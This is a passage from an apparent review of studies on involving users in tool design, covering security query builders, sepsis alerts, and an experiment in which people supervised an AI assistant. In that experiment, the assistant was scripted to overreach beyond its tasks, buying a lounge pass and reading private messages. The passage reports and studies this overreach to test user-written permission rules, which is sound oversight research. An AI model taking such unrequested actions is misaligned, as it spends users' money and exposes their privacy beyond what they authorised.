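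Analysts said the tools saved time, but the study did not measure whether analysts found more attacks or made fewer mistakes when using them. A tool that saves time could still reduce safety. For example, if the query builder put a wrong value into a search, the search might return nothing, and an analyst might conclude that no attack had taken place. To detect such errors, researchers could give analysts past incidents with known answers and compare their conclusions with and without the tool.

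### Rules that users write themselves

The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gave users more formal power. Ting Yan recruited 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant as it handled email, travel and shopping over the same simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

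Participants in one group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group began by writing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

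| | Approved every action | Model review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when participants were asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

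Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and their rules had allowed the other 15 automatically. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. "Ask first" is less cautious than it looks, because people may approve the action when prompted.

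This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the people who wrote them approved more overreach than the other groups did. Approval fatigue probably isn't the reason, because the group that received the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. Part of the gap in approvals is a selection effect, since participants who had chosen "never" were not asked about those actions. But that effect can't explain the gap in blocking, which counts all the actions, including those the rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected and read the prompts less carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

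Participants had to choose rules for private information without knowing what the assistant would try to do. Both actions in this category turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". If all had, the group's blocking rate would have risen from 40% to 54%, the same as with model review. But in real life, a ban on reading private messages could prevent useful work.

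Approving an action that went beyond the task was not always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants were asked 56 times to approve something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved it 24 times. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

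Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between those who wrote rules and the others. A designer who asked only whether users felt in control would have missed the difference in protection.

Sessions in the experiment took only about 11 minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Yan recruited over half of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original, randomly assigned sample. The arrangements differed in more than who wrote the rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of users writing their own rules. To isolate it, Yan could give some participants rules that others had written and see whether they answered the same prompts differently.

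Yan suggests showing users examples of what an "ask first" rule would cover and proposing narrower rules based on their repeated decisions. For example, someone who always approves messages to a colleague could allow those messages without review but still review messages to strangers.

### Better fit without better foresight

The cases are easier to reconcile if involving users helps mainly by giving designers information about the users' work. Clinicians knew that they would distrust an alert they could not check at the bedside, and security analysts knew which logs their searches had to cover. Developers could not easily have learned either fact from a test set. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, participants had to predict what an unfamiliar assistant would do, and knowing their own preferences was not enough.

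This explanation is tentative because the participants also differed. The clinicians and analysts were professionals who used their tools for months and could learn from mistakes, while Yan's participants had one short session and could not revise their rules after seeing the results. Experienced users might write better rules, particularly if the software showed them which past actions each rule would have blocked.

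Involving users can also make a measure more acceptable by weakening it. Clinicians have good reason to want fewer and later alerts, but a patient may be harmed if an alert comes too late. Henry and colleagues do not report how much warning time TREWS lost by waiting for organ dysfunction. The delay may still have helped patients overall if clinicians would otherwise have ignored the alerts. The developers could have checked this by recording when the earlier alerts would have appeared and comparing patient outcomes. The same conflict can arise with the fairness checklists that practitioners helped to design, since most of the people those checklists protect work outside the practitioners' organizations.

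### Leadership support and money

Organisations that involve users often give a project other advantages too. The TREWS team attended staff meetings and answered questions throughout the rollout. Duke changed how it assessed doctors and paid for a new clinical post. In the security study, a well-placed employee vouched for the students, who could get approvals just by mentioning that employee or copying them into a message. The company also had two researchers building tools for its analysts, partly funded by American government grants.

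Any of these advantages could increase adoption without users' advice. They are hard to separate in the case of the query builder. It improved when analysts contributed their own examples, but most did so only because the director told them to. An enthusiastic director might have achieved much the same with a tool bought from a vendor, if somebody had adapted it to the company's logs.

A hospital group could test the advice more directly by giving all its wards the same sepsis model, training and technical support, but letting staff help design the alerts in a randomly chosen half. It would need to count late treatments and deaths as well as answered alerts, in case the staff's changes made the alerts more popular with staff but worse at protecting patients.
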